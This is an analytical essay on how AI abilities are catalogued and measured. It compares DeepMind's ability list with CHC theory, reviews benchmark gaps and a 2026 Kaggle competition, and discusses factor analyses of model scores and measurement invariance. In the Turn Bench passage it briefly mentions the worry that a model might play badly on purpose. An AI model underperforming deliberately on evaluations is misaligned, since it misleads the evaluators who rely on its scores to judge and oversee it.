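When DeepMind's researchers sorted existing benchmarks by the abilities on their list, they found useful ones for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the useful benchmarks were fully public, so the answers could have been in models' training data. The gap in social cognition is the most credible because Tolan and colleagues had found a similar one five years earlier, using a different list of abilities and different benchmarks.

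Metacognition shows why some of the gaps exist. A system is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The obvious test is to ask for a confidence figure with each answer, but the figure may have no influence on what the system then does. A developer who entered DeepMind's competition for new benchmarks suggests a betting game instead, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. Suppose that a right answer wins 1 dollar, a wrong answer loses 4 and declining to answer costs nothing. With a probability p of being right, the expected gain from answering is

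p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is positive only if p is above 0.8, so a system that answers is acting as if it were more than 80% confident. The tester can narrow down the implied confidence by changing the stakes. The calculation assumes that the system aims for the highest expected winnings regardless of risk, which the tester would have to check.

The competition ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026 on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* set the prize pool at $200,000 and asked for tests of the four neglected faculties plus executive functions. In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), one entrant explains the premise that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is solving a new problem or matching a pattern from its training data.

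The developer won a prize for executive functions with Turn Bench, a set of simple games, rather than with the betting game. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. In the battle games, the player leads three creatures against another three and must work out from the results which types beat which. Each game has four variants, with 100 scenarios per variant.

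In one farm game, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a "critical mistake" and then kept building. In a battle game, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba found a good match-up on its third turn but spent many more turns re-testing the bad ones. It committed to a plan around turn 13, when the rules reversed, and did not adapt. All five people who tried the games found them easy.

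Turn Bench therefore tested behaviour that a mathematics benchmark would probably miss. But five people are far too few for a human baseline. The larger problem, as the developer acknowledges, is that a good evaluation should either closely match the intended use or give stable results across different prompts and contexts, and Turn Bench "achieves neither".

In the metacognition track, *Prajna-Bench* (2026) compared seven models on 100 items each, over three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.58, and the lowest score was 0.30. Chance would not easily explain differences this large. But the entrant devised the scale, so a score of 0.58 does not by itself show how close the model is to human metacognition.

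Information about the grand prizes is poor. According to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, a site about software tools, one went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The piece also reports complaints on Hacker News that AI had written another winning entry. It does not examine that entry's benchmark, which could be sound even if AI wrote it. In their talk *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (2026), Kaggle's Nicholas Kang and Michael Aaron discuss the difficulty of judging such entries. Kang says that assessing innovation and creativity still takes human experts, and that getting them to agree takes work.

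ARC-AGI-3, a test from outside the competition, also covers learning. It places an AI agent in unfamiliar environments that resemble video games, where it has to explore, plan and sometimes work out the goal. Some of the games are secret, so developers cannot train on them. When ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the test, awarded a first milestone prize of $37,500, the games were still easy for people and hard for AI systems.

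The neglected faculties have more tests than they did in March 2026. It is harder to see progress in measuring them well, because a new game or question set needs a proper human sample and evidence that its scores predict performance on other tasks. Until it has both, it adds a test for a listed ability but shows little about that ability.

An ability that already has many tests can still be partly untested. DeepMind had named perception as an area with useful benchmarks. In November 2026, however, Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, introduced 544 elementary questions, grouped into 136 families of four related questions, to test whether models are reliable. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try.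 Their average fell to 85.6% when a family counted only if the model solved every variant across repeated attempts.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, including misjudged positions and directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Many visual errors were to be expected, since 58% of the questions contained an image. Still, locating and counting objects are sub-abilities in DeepMind's list, so an evaluator who looked only at the ten main headings would have missed them. An evaluator who used the full list would also have needed to check how consistently a model passed the existing tests.

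### CHC theory and DeepMind's list side by side

The two lists both have ten headings, but few of them match one to one.

| CHC broad ability | Place in DeepMind's list | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension-knowledge | Memory, perception | DeepMind separates stored facts from understanding language |
| Fluid reasoning | Reasoning, problem solving | DeepMind separates types of inference from solving novel puzzles |
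| Working memory | Executive functions | A broad ability in CHC, one of six parts in DeepMind's list |
| Learning efficiency | Learning, memory | DeepMind separates acquiring information from keeping it |
| Retrieval fluency | Memory, executive functions | DeepMind puts recall under memory and producing varied ideas under flexibility |
| Visual processing | Perception, problem solving, executive functions | DeepMind separates seeing from spatial reasoning and mental rotation |
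| Auditory processing | Perception | Close agreement, but DeepMind joins it with vision |
| Processing speed | None | DeepMind would measure speed across all faculties |
| Quantitative knowledge | Memory, reasoning, problem solving | DeepMind spreads mathematics over three faculties |
| Reading and writing | Perception, generation | DeepMind separates input from output |
| None | Metacognition | No CHC heading |
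| None | Social cognition | No heading among the ten, though some longer CHC lists add emotional intelligence |
| Parts of several | Attention | No separate CHC heading |

The lists agree most on the senses and reasoning, and differ most on memory. CHC theory treats general knowledge as a separate ability. DeepMind counts it as memory, together with past events and practised skills, and puts acquiring anything new under learning. Its researchers admit that a test may not be able to separate learning from memory. If a system cannot name 20 words two days after seeing them, it may never have stored them or may have lost them since. A tester could find out which by asking for the words straight away and again after the delay.

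CHC theory gives working memory its own heading. DeepMind classes it as an executive function because manipulating information in mind combines memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. DeepMind also makes planning a main part of executive functions, but Hendrycks and colleagues had to fit it under on-the-spot reasoning, where it is worth one point in a hundred. They did test planning, but a system that failed completely at it would lose only that point.

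Their plan also covers metacognition more than its headings suggest, since four points under memory retrieval are for avoiding false answers. But these points are only a partial substitute for a test of metacognition, because a system can give fewer false answers by knowing more facts, without getting better at judging when it does not know.

Speed makes up 10% of Hendrycks and colleagues' total, but the same model would earn a higher speed score on faster hardware without being able to do anything new. DeepMind leaves speed out of its list of faculties for this reason, but recommends that evaluators record response times throughout. A system that fixes a software fault in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Reporting the time next to the result keeps this information without mixing it into a score for ability.

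### Abilities that appear more than once

GPT-5's weak vision lowered its scores under several CHC headings, and the many overlaps in DeepMind's list could also let one weakness lower several scores. Mathematics appears as subject knowledge, as reasoning and as problem solving. Intuitive physics appears as both remembered knowledge and problem solving. Grammar and word choice appear under both written and spoken output. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge some of the overlap, noting for instance that psychologists often class the control of attention as an executive function. The two composite faculties overlap with the rest on purpose.

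How much this matters depends on how an evaluator combines the scores. Suppose that poor visual counting lowers a system's scores in perception and problem solving by 20 points each, out of 100. An equally weighted average over ten faculties then falls by four points, rather than the two it would fall if the fault counted under only one faculty. DeepMind does not propose an average. If an evaluator requires a minimum score in all ten faculties, one shortfall fails the system and a second does not change the result. But a developer reading the profile could still try to fix the system's problem solving when the fault is in its vision.

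Better test design can help show why a system fails a question. One question in Humanity's First Exam asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, in order. To answer it, a system has to read the words, find the letters, tell the colours apart and list them in the right order, so a wrong answer could have several causes. A tester could give the same system a written description of every letter and its colour. If the system then answers correctly, the weakness is probably visual. Khoja and Hiscott's comparison of pictured and verbal versions of Raven's matrices worked the same way.

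This method can separate abilities in a particular system without assuming that they are separate in all systems. Researchers would have to test whether the scores of many AI systems divide into the abilities on DeepMind's list or CHC theory's, because the lists alone don't show this.

### Abilities that people lack

A list of human abilities has no obvious place for things that only machines can do. DeepMind makes one exception, for direct text input. People take in writing through sight or touch, while a language model receives it as tokens, which are short strings of characters converted into numbers. This spares the model from having to pick out letters by sight, but it also loses information, which shows in models' trouble with spelling and their sensitivity to small changes in a text.

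Burnell and colleagues include text perception because so much of what current systems do depends on it. They regard it as an easier form of reading, and they say that, at a minimum, an AGI should understand a text as well as a person who sees it on a page. This keeps the human standard but applies it to comprehension, however the system receives the text.

Other abilities have even less of a human equivalent. Burnell and colleagues mention LiDAR, which measures distances by timing reflected laser light, and native image generation, but leave adding them to later versions of the list. Hendrycks and colleagues already give three points under visual processing for generating images and video. Neither approach shows an evaluator how good a LiDAR system needs to be. A criterion-referenced score, such as whether a car detects a pedestrian in the dark at 100 metres, is enough for that and requires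 no human sample.

Abilities missing from the list are a more serious problem for a coverage map than headings with no tests. An evaluator can see that "metacognition" has no tests beside it, but if a new machine ability has no heading, the map looks complete. Burnell and colleagues are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that do not fit their list neatly, so someone has to look for these separately, for example by studying unexpected successes in actual use.

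### Behaviour, dangerous skills and many copies

Ability lists also leave some things out deliberately. The largest omission is propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Two systems that plan equally well may differ in how readily they take risks or how closely they follow their users' wishes. DeepMind considers propensities essential to decisions about release but leaves them to other tests.

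In practice, it is hard to separate a model's ability from its tendencies, such as how much risk it takes. Kang and Aaron describe a poker tournament between models in which xAI's Grok frequently bet everything it had. Some newer models played worse than their predecessors because they were more averse to risk. Anyone who read the results as a measure of ability alone would conclude that the newer models were less capable. Turn Bench's developer also worries that a model might play badly on purpose, and concludes that a score always reflects both the model's ability and how well the prompt elicits it.

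Lists of human abilities also omit specialised dangerous skills. DeepMind's list includes deception and persuasion, as social skills that may be harmful depending on the context, but it has no heading for breaking into a computer network or growing a pathogen. These skills combine specialist knowledge with problem solving, and a score that averages over many subjects could hide a high level of skill in one of them. Intelligence tests are even less likely to cover these skills, because too few people in an ordinary sample have them to produce a factor. An evaluator worried about a particular harm will do better to start from that harm and list the steps that lead to it.

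Nor do the lists cover what many copies of a system can do together. DeepMind has a heading for cooperation, but this describes how well one system works with others. Numbers alone can change the outcome. If one copy has a 2% chance of solving a problem, 200 independent copies have a chance of

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 0.98

that at least one of them will succeed. The gain is smaller if the copies make the same mistakes, and it is useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. Even so, an ability profile of one copy would give no hint of it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, with their tools and any other AI systems they can call on, which would capture part of the effect. Someone would still have to decide how many copies to run.

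### Whether a gap predicts failure at real work

An untested ability on a list matters in practice only if systems weak in that ability fail at work that seems to need it. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will leave a system unable to do some tasks that most people can do. For example, they expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complex dealings with people. The predictions are reasonable, but Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to gather the evidence.

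Employers and psychologists have long compared people's test scores with their performance at work, so there is a good deal of evidence about how the two are related in people. That evidence does not automatically apply to machines. A language model that fails a strict memory test may still do the work by consulting stored notes, as a forgetful person might. Tolan and colleagues' links between abilities and jobs came from expert judgments about what tasks require of people, so they do not show whether a machine's test scores predict its performance at work either.

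How a test is set up can also create or remove a gap. Kang recounts that a competing AI company objected to its model's results on a Kaggle benchmark and reran the test with compaction, a feature that condenses earlier material to free up space. Kaggle had not switched it on for any model. With compaction, the same model scored substantially better. An evaluator who took the first score as a weakness of the product would have been wrong about how it performed for customers who used the feature.

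Errors in the other direction are just as likely. A system may do well under every heading and still fail at long jobs because it is slightly unreliable. If it gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake is 0.97²³, or just under 50%. Rojas makes the same general point about the models that scored 96 to 98% on Humanity's First Exam. None of the lists includes reliability as a separate faculty, and an average score on each faculty will not reveal it.

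Work can also depend on details that no general list would suggest. Kang describes a wastewater engineer in Turkey with 20 years of experience who knew of fatal accidents in which workers had not followed safety protocols. The engineer built a benchmark to test whether AI could help prevent such accidents. DeepMind's heading for specialist knowledge could include wastewater treatment, but nothing in it would lead an AI researcher to ask about those protocols. GDPval would also be unlikely to include these protocols, because it selects occupations by their total wages. Kang estimates that the world has about 30,000 AI researchers and 30 million software engineers and other technical professionals, and most of the people AI is supposed to help are in neither group.

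Burnell and colleagues would accept much of this criticism. They call their list a starting point and expect to revise it. They also describe tests of real deployments as "absolutely critical" and offer ability tests as a complement, to explain why a system failed and what a developer might improve. Using both kinds of test makes sense. If GDPval shows that a model writes poor legal briefs, a developer would still want to know whether the model misread the documents, lost track of the argument or overlooked an error in its draft.

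The reply is less convincing as a defence of the list's coverage, because an evaluator can always revise a starting point after the fact. A stronger test would fix the predictions in advance. Researchers could measure the ability profiles of several dozen systems, ask experts which faculties each of a few hundred work tasks requires, and use both to predict which systems will fail at which tasks. They could then compare these predictions with ones based only on each system's overall score. If the profiles predicted failures better, evaluators would have good reason to fill the gaps the lists reveal. If not, the headings might still help people organise their tests, but a heading with no tests under it would not be a warning about how a system will perform at work.

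## Do the abilities of AI systems group together as human abilities do?

The most direct way to test whether the categories in CHC theory or DeepMind's list apply to AI systems is to analyze the systems' scores as psychologists analyzed people's. Researchers have published at least six such analyses since 2023. Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on the others too, and this tendency is stronger than in people. But nobody has yet recovered the broad abilities of CHC theory from models' scores, and much of the general factor may only reflect how large or how new a model is.

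### Models in place of people

The calculation is the same one Spearman began with, but with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects.

Psychologists try to sample people at random from a population, but there is no settled population of AI models to sample from, and many models are closely related. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They cut these to 591 because so many were slight variations of one another, and keeping them all would have counted nearly the same model many times. They made the final cut by comparing the models' names, which is only a rough guide to how similar the models are.

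Models appear in a known chronological order, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Developers build each one to improve on its predecessors, so later models are better than early ones at nearly everything. The models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers work to raise scores on the main benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Models also have a design feature with no human counterpart, the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), which predicts scores on most benchmarks fairly well.

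### Results from 2023 and 2024

The first analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), used the scores of 29 language models, most of them from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors together accounted for 82% of the variance, and the researchers named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as the researchers had expected with so few language models, but a second statistical method produced much the same grouping.

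These factors do not match the human ones well. The comprehension factor combined summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage, which CHC theory would class as reading, with recalling facts, which it would class as knowledge. The language modelling factor matches no CHC category, and it may partly reflect how the tasks were scored, since three of the four tasks that defined it used the same unusual measure of prediction error.

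Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following users' requests, scored higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). An advantage of studying machines is that a developer can change one step of training and see which abilities change. But Burnell and colleagues could only compare existing models, and the tuned ones also differed from the rest in other ways.

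Ilić and Gignac tested CHC theory more directly. They chose 12 tests in advance to represent four of its broad abilities, with three each for fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 usual in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

The four-ability model failed, however, because its best-fitting version gave two of the abilities negative leftover variance, which is impossible. The data supported only the general factor and a single narrower one, which merged knowledge with reading. The three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, so a model's score on law and ethics was almost interchangeable with its score on medicine and health, whereas few lawyers know medicine as well as they know law.

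The reasoning tests did not all group together, as the human categories would predict. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, both made of mathematical word problems. It correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, a sentence-completion test that the researchers had classed as reading. The 2023 study had labelled HellaSwag "domain knowledge", but there too it grouped with the reading tasks. Two teams with expertise in human cognition had therefore classed the same benchmark under different abilities, and the scores supported neither classification.

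The general factor is much stronger in models than in people, which Ilić and Gignac attribute partly to the tests. Some had over a thousand questions, and models don't get tired, so little random error weakened the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure. The tests were also more alike than those in a full intelligence battery, since all used text and none covered spatial ability.

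The 2024 paper calls the factor "artificial general ability", a neutral name that leaves open whether it is intelligence. Gignac had argued earlier, with Eva Szodorai, that intelligence is the capacity to complete novel tasks and that current models may instead show "artificial achievement", as a pupil does who has studied the material. Correlations cannot settle the question. Models that had absorbed more of the internet would do better on every test of absorbed knowledge, and models that were better at new problems would do better on every test of new problems, so all the correlations would be positive in either case. To separate the two, a tester needs tasks that could not have appeared in any model's training data.

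### A general factor made from the calendar

Test scores can correlate even when they don't reflect a shared ability. If a researcher tested children from 4 to 16 as one group, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size, because both increase with age. Similarly, AI models' scores on tests of different abilities could correlate if models released later tend to score higher on all of them.

Suppose that 12 benchmarks have nothing in common except that newer models do better on all of them, and that release date explains half the variance of each. With everything on a standard scale (average 0, standard deviation 1), a model's score on benchmark i is

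scoreᵢ = √0.5 × date + √0.5 × restᵢ

where restᵢ is unrelated to the date and to the rest of every other benchmark. The correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings on the date, √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5.

Several of the 2026 studies use principal components, a close relative of factor analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible. When n benchmarks all correlate at r, its share is

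(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n = (1 + 11 × 0.5) ÷ 12 = 54%

The other 11 components each explain about 4% of the variance. An analyst who did not know the release dates would report a general ability about as dominant as the one found in humans, even though these benchmarks have no ability in common. If the date explained 70% of each benchmark's variance, the first component's share would be 72.5%.

Researchers can correct for this by predicting each score from the date and analysing only the differences between actual and predicted scores. In the example, every correlation would then drop to zero, and each component would account for one twelfth of the variance. In real data, the size of the drop measures how much the date contributed to the correlations.

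### What remains after removing size and date

Three studies have made this kind of correction. Kearns used the largest sample, 4,395 openly available models with scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and logic puzzles. Krakauer gathered published scores for 39 models, of which 19 had results on all five of the main benchmarks. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on each of these benchmarks, so the invented figure of one half is realistic.

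The most recent study, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), uses data from a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. Its 12 benchmarks include tests of science knowledge, coding and long documents, and four "economic" tests, such as GDPval, that imitate paid work. Only 96 entries had scores on all 12, and some were the same model at different reasoning settings. Zhu corrected for release date rather than model size because companies now rarely publish the size of their best models.

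| Study | Removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The general factor shrinks but remains in every case. Zhu's figure is the least certain. Given the sample size, the true change could be anything from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

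The remaining correlation does not have to come from a general ability either. A straight-line trend in time only roughly accounts for everything that improves a model. If two companies release models in the same week, and one has more computing power, cleaner data and better methods of final training, its model will probably do better on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu acknowledges that the correction also removes some real differences in ability, because newer models are more capable. Similarly, taking age out of the children's scores would remove the false link between vocabulary and shoe size, but also much of the real growth in the children's vocabulary.

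Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor a proxy for model size. Before any correction, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance in the puzzle scores, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Size is therefore the most important known influence on the factor, but it leaves slightly more than half of the differences unexplained.

To separate size from ability, Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities" model. Each ability depends on the logarithm of a model's size plus a remainder of its own, and the benchmark scores depend on the abilities plus error. The scores also go through a conversion:

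converted score = log((score − chance) ÷ (1 − score))

Here "chance" is the score expected from guessing. On a test with two answer options, a score of 75% converts to 0 and a score of 95% to 2.2, so improvements near the maximum score count for more. With both changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. One related most to simple counting and reading formulas, one to sarcasm and common-sense causes, and one to keeping track of many steps.

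Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was an illusion created by size. But the conversion alone broke up the general factor. In the thesis's version with the conversion and no size term, the three factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, and adding size changed almost nothing. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 92%.

Including the size term improved the fit on measures that penalise complexity but made it slightly worse on others. The structured model also predicted left-out puzzle types better than a method using principal components in 12 of 19 cases, though chance could easily produce that margin.

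### Whether the general factor is weakening

If labs once built their models in the same way and now specialise, the correlations between benchmarks should fall over time. To test this, Krakauer divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component separately for each, using benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
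|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies moved from building larger models to reasoning models, specialised coding skills and outside tools. This is plausible, but the 64% is not evidence for it. With only four models and four tests, chance correlations in random scores are enough for the first component to explain about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer's own simulations show that even with seven models, one random data set in 20 reaches 64%. Krakauer does acknowledge that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

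The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, since both periods passed the same check against random data, but the figures come from only eight and seven models. The fall could also be a ceiling effect rather than a sign of specialisation. By 2024 the leading models were close to the maximum score on some of these benchmarks, and once most scores lie between 85 and 95%, small errors and quirks of wording account for more of the remaining differences. Correlations would then fall even if every lab still built its models in the same way.

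Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs between abilities. After the first component was removed from the five main benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing the component is enough to produce almost exactly this average. The component weights the five benchmarks about equally, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. Only departures from that average are informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated, at 0.59, as did school arithmetic and coding, at 0.53. These links may be real, but they are based on 19 models.

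### Why the count runs from one factor to eight

The studies disagree about the number of factors largely because they use different rules for when to stop adding factors. Most of the rules start from eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each component accounts for, in units of one benchmark's variance. With 12 benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. In the calendar example, the first was 6.5 and the other 11 were 0.5 each.

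Under Kaiser's rule, an analyst keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the factor accounts for more variance than a single benchmark. In parallel analysis, the analyst generates random data with the same number of AI models and benchmarks and keeps only factors with eigenvalues larger than those from the random data. Other criteria compare how well factor models with different numbers of factors fit the data and penalize each added factor.

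In Zhu's data the first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second 0.91, so both Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis indicated one factor. The Bayesian information criterion, which is based on model fit, indicated four. In Krakauer's analysis of six benchmarks and nine models, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. This is high enough to count as a second factor under Kaiser's rule but not under parallel analysis, because the second eigenvalue in random data of the same size reached 1.92.

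Sample size also affects how many factors an analysis keeps. With 96 models, a second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to pass Zhu's parallel analysis. With 4,395 models and 19 tests, random eigenvalues barely exceed 1, so much weaker factors can pass. This is probably one reason Kearns kept five.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, the highest count. They combined Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, with a requirement that the factors cover 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors when the number of models is so close to the number of tasks. Even if the 44 tasks were entirely unrelated, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1 by chance.

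Maimon and colleagues found that their eight factors changed little when they left out 30% of the models or any single task. When they used six or seven factors instead, some of the skills merged or disappeared, and when they used nine or ten, some factors were redundant. They say they are not claiming that eight is the right number. Two of the eight factors are also weak, with no task loading above 0.4.

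Their method also assumes that the factors are uncorrelated. This rules out a general factor like the one in human ability hierarchies, which explains the correlations among the abilities below it. One analysis can therefore find eight separate skills and another a single dominant factor in much the same table of scores.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number of factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
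| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Hull method, a balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis gave 1, which fitted poorly | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

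Testing predictions avoids the need to choose a rule for the number of factors. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict models' scores on it from the other 11, using either their plain average or each model's scores on three factors. For the four economic benchmarks, the average accounted for 77% of the variance and the three factors for 81%. The gain was small but larger than chance would explain, and it was similar for the other eight benchmarks. So the scores contain some information that a single number loses, even though parallel analysis had found only one factor.

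That result came from linear methods, which add up weighted scores. With tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, the three factors predicted worse than the plain average on all four economic benchmarks. The trees were less accurate overall and had only 96 cases to learn from, so the linear result deserves more weight. But when one economic benchmark was hidden, the others remained in the data, as did a harder edition of one of them. Some of the gain may therefore come from these closely related benchmarks rather than from any broad ability. Zhu did not run the better test of hiding all the related benchmarks at once.

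### The missing human abilities

On present evidence, the broad abilities of CHC theory have not appeared in models' scores. In the one study that specified them in advance, the researchers had to abandon their plan, and studies that derived groupings from the data found ones that cut across the human abilities. In Maimon and colleagues' results, a mathematics test shares a factor with summarizing stories faithfully, while school word problems also share a factor with medical exam questions. When Zhu extracted three factors despite the rule, one of them combined graduate-level science, reading long documents and following instructions. In CHC theory, these would fall under knowledge, reading and perhaps working memory.

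Existing benchmarks could hardly have revealed the human list of abilities in AI systems, even if it applied to them. To identify an ability reliably as a separate factor, an analyst needs at least three tests that depend mainly on it. No analysis so far has included three tests of hearing, of visual processing, of processing speed or of memory after a delay. Zhu had to exclude the only benchmark with images because too few of the models had been tested on it. Most benchmarks were also built around a format, such as answering questions or summarising, and draw on several abilities at once. Burnell and colleagues noted this in 2023 and called for tasks built around specific abilities.

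Even with a perfect set of tests, factor analysis would miss some abilities, because it derives factors from differences between models' scores. If every model in a sample scores zero for an ability, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did for memory storage, that ability correlates with nothing and cannot form a factor, however important it is. The same happens when every model gets full marks.

Kearns concludes that researchers cannot apply CHC theory to models without distorting it and should instead build a taxonomy from models' own scores. The failures so far support the weaker conclusion that nobody has yet shown that the human structure transfers to models, or tested this fairly. A fair test would need models from many developers released within a few months of each other, several purpose-built tests for each ability, and a prediction, made in advance, of which tests should group together.

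Until then, an evaluator cannot treat one test as a measure of every ability under its CHC heading. A psychologist can infer something about a child's general knowledge from two vocabulary tests because a century of data links vocabulary to general knowledge. The HellaSwag result shows how easily the same kind of inference can fail for a model.

A strong general factor does not imply that a model is about equally capable in different areas, because correlations do not depend on how high the scores are overall. Suppose that three models score 60, 75 and 90 in mathematics and 2, 3 and 4 in long-term memory. The correlation is a perfect 1 and one factor explains all the variation, yet all three models have what researchers call a jagged profile, with far larger gaps between strengths and weaknesses than people show. Someone who knew only the best model's mathematics score and the general factor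 would correctly guess that it had the best memory of the three, but would not know that it could remember almost nothing.

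## Does a human test measure the same ability in an AI system?

A person's test score is evidence of ability because researchers learned from earlier test-takers how scores relate to ability. The same score from an AI system is equally good evidence only if scores relate to ability in the same way for AI systems. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and they routinely check it between countries, sexes and language groups. Researchers have seldom checked it between people and AI systems, and when they have, it has often not held.

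### Equal ability, equal scores

The psychologist William Meredith defined measurement invariance formally in 1993. Among test-takers of equal ability, the distribution of scores must be the same in every group:

P(score ≤ x | ability = a, group = g) = P(score ≤ x | ability = a)

This has to hold for every score x, ability a and group g. Groups can still have different average scores on an invariant test, but only because their members differ in ability.

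Researchers usually check the condition in stages. They fit the factor model (score = intercept + loading × ability + error) to each group separately and see how many of its parts match across the groups.

| Grade of invariance | What must match | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The factors, and which tests belong to each | The broad structure of abilities |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences in ability within each group |
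| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average ability between groups |
| Strict | Also the spread of the errors | Raw scores, including their precision |

Suppose a reasoning test has an intercept of 10 and a loading of 5 for people, with ability measured in standard deviations from the human average. A person who scores 20 has an estimated ability of (20 − 10) ÷ 5 = 2.0, which is about the 98th percentile. Now suppose training on similar puzzles raised the intercept for a family of AI models to 16. A model that scores 20 then has an ability of only (20 − 16) ÷ 5 = 0.8, which is about the 79th percentile.

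Comparisons within this family of models are still sound because the loading has not changed. Scores of 20 and 25 imply a difference in ability of 1.0 whichever intercept is right. If the models' loading were 2.5 instead of 5, the same five points would mean a difference of 2.0, and comparisons within the family that assumed a loading of 5 would also be wrong.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) requires at least scalar invariance for any direct comparison of human and model scores, or an equivalent condition when answers are on an ordered scale.

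The same problem can affect a single question. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) uses the example of a mathematics test taken by native English speakers and people still learning English. A wordy question may be harder for the learners even if they are just as good at mathematics. Psychologists call this differential item functioning.

### The wrong population and the wrong construct

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that reading a model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait is an "ontological error" unless the test has been validated again on models. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but that number isn't a heart rate, because a robot has no pulse.

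Their argument combines two objections that call for different remedies. The first is that the test's loadings and difficulties come from the wrong population. Publishers estimate them from a sample of people, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and an AI model does not belong to that population. Nobody gives young children a university admissions test, for similar reasons. If this were the only problem, researchers could solve it by re-estimating the loadings and difficulties from a sample of models.

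The other objection is that the construct itself may not apply to AI systems. A digit-recall test measures working memory in humans, who can hold only a few items and lose them quickly, whereas a language model can consult the digits in its context window at every step. Calibrating the test on a thousand models could produce precise scores, but they would probably not measure working memory in the human sense. Researchers would first need a theory of which abilities vary among models.

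Both objections are strong reasons not to assume that a human test measures the same ability in an AI system, but neither proves that no human test does. Sühr and colleagues treat invariance as something to test, despite the blanket instruction in their title. Researchers have not yet established even the lowest grade of invariance for the CHC abilities, because they have not recovered the same factors from models' scores as from people's.

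### Evidence from questionnaires

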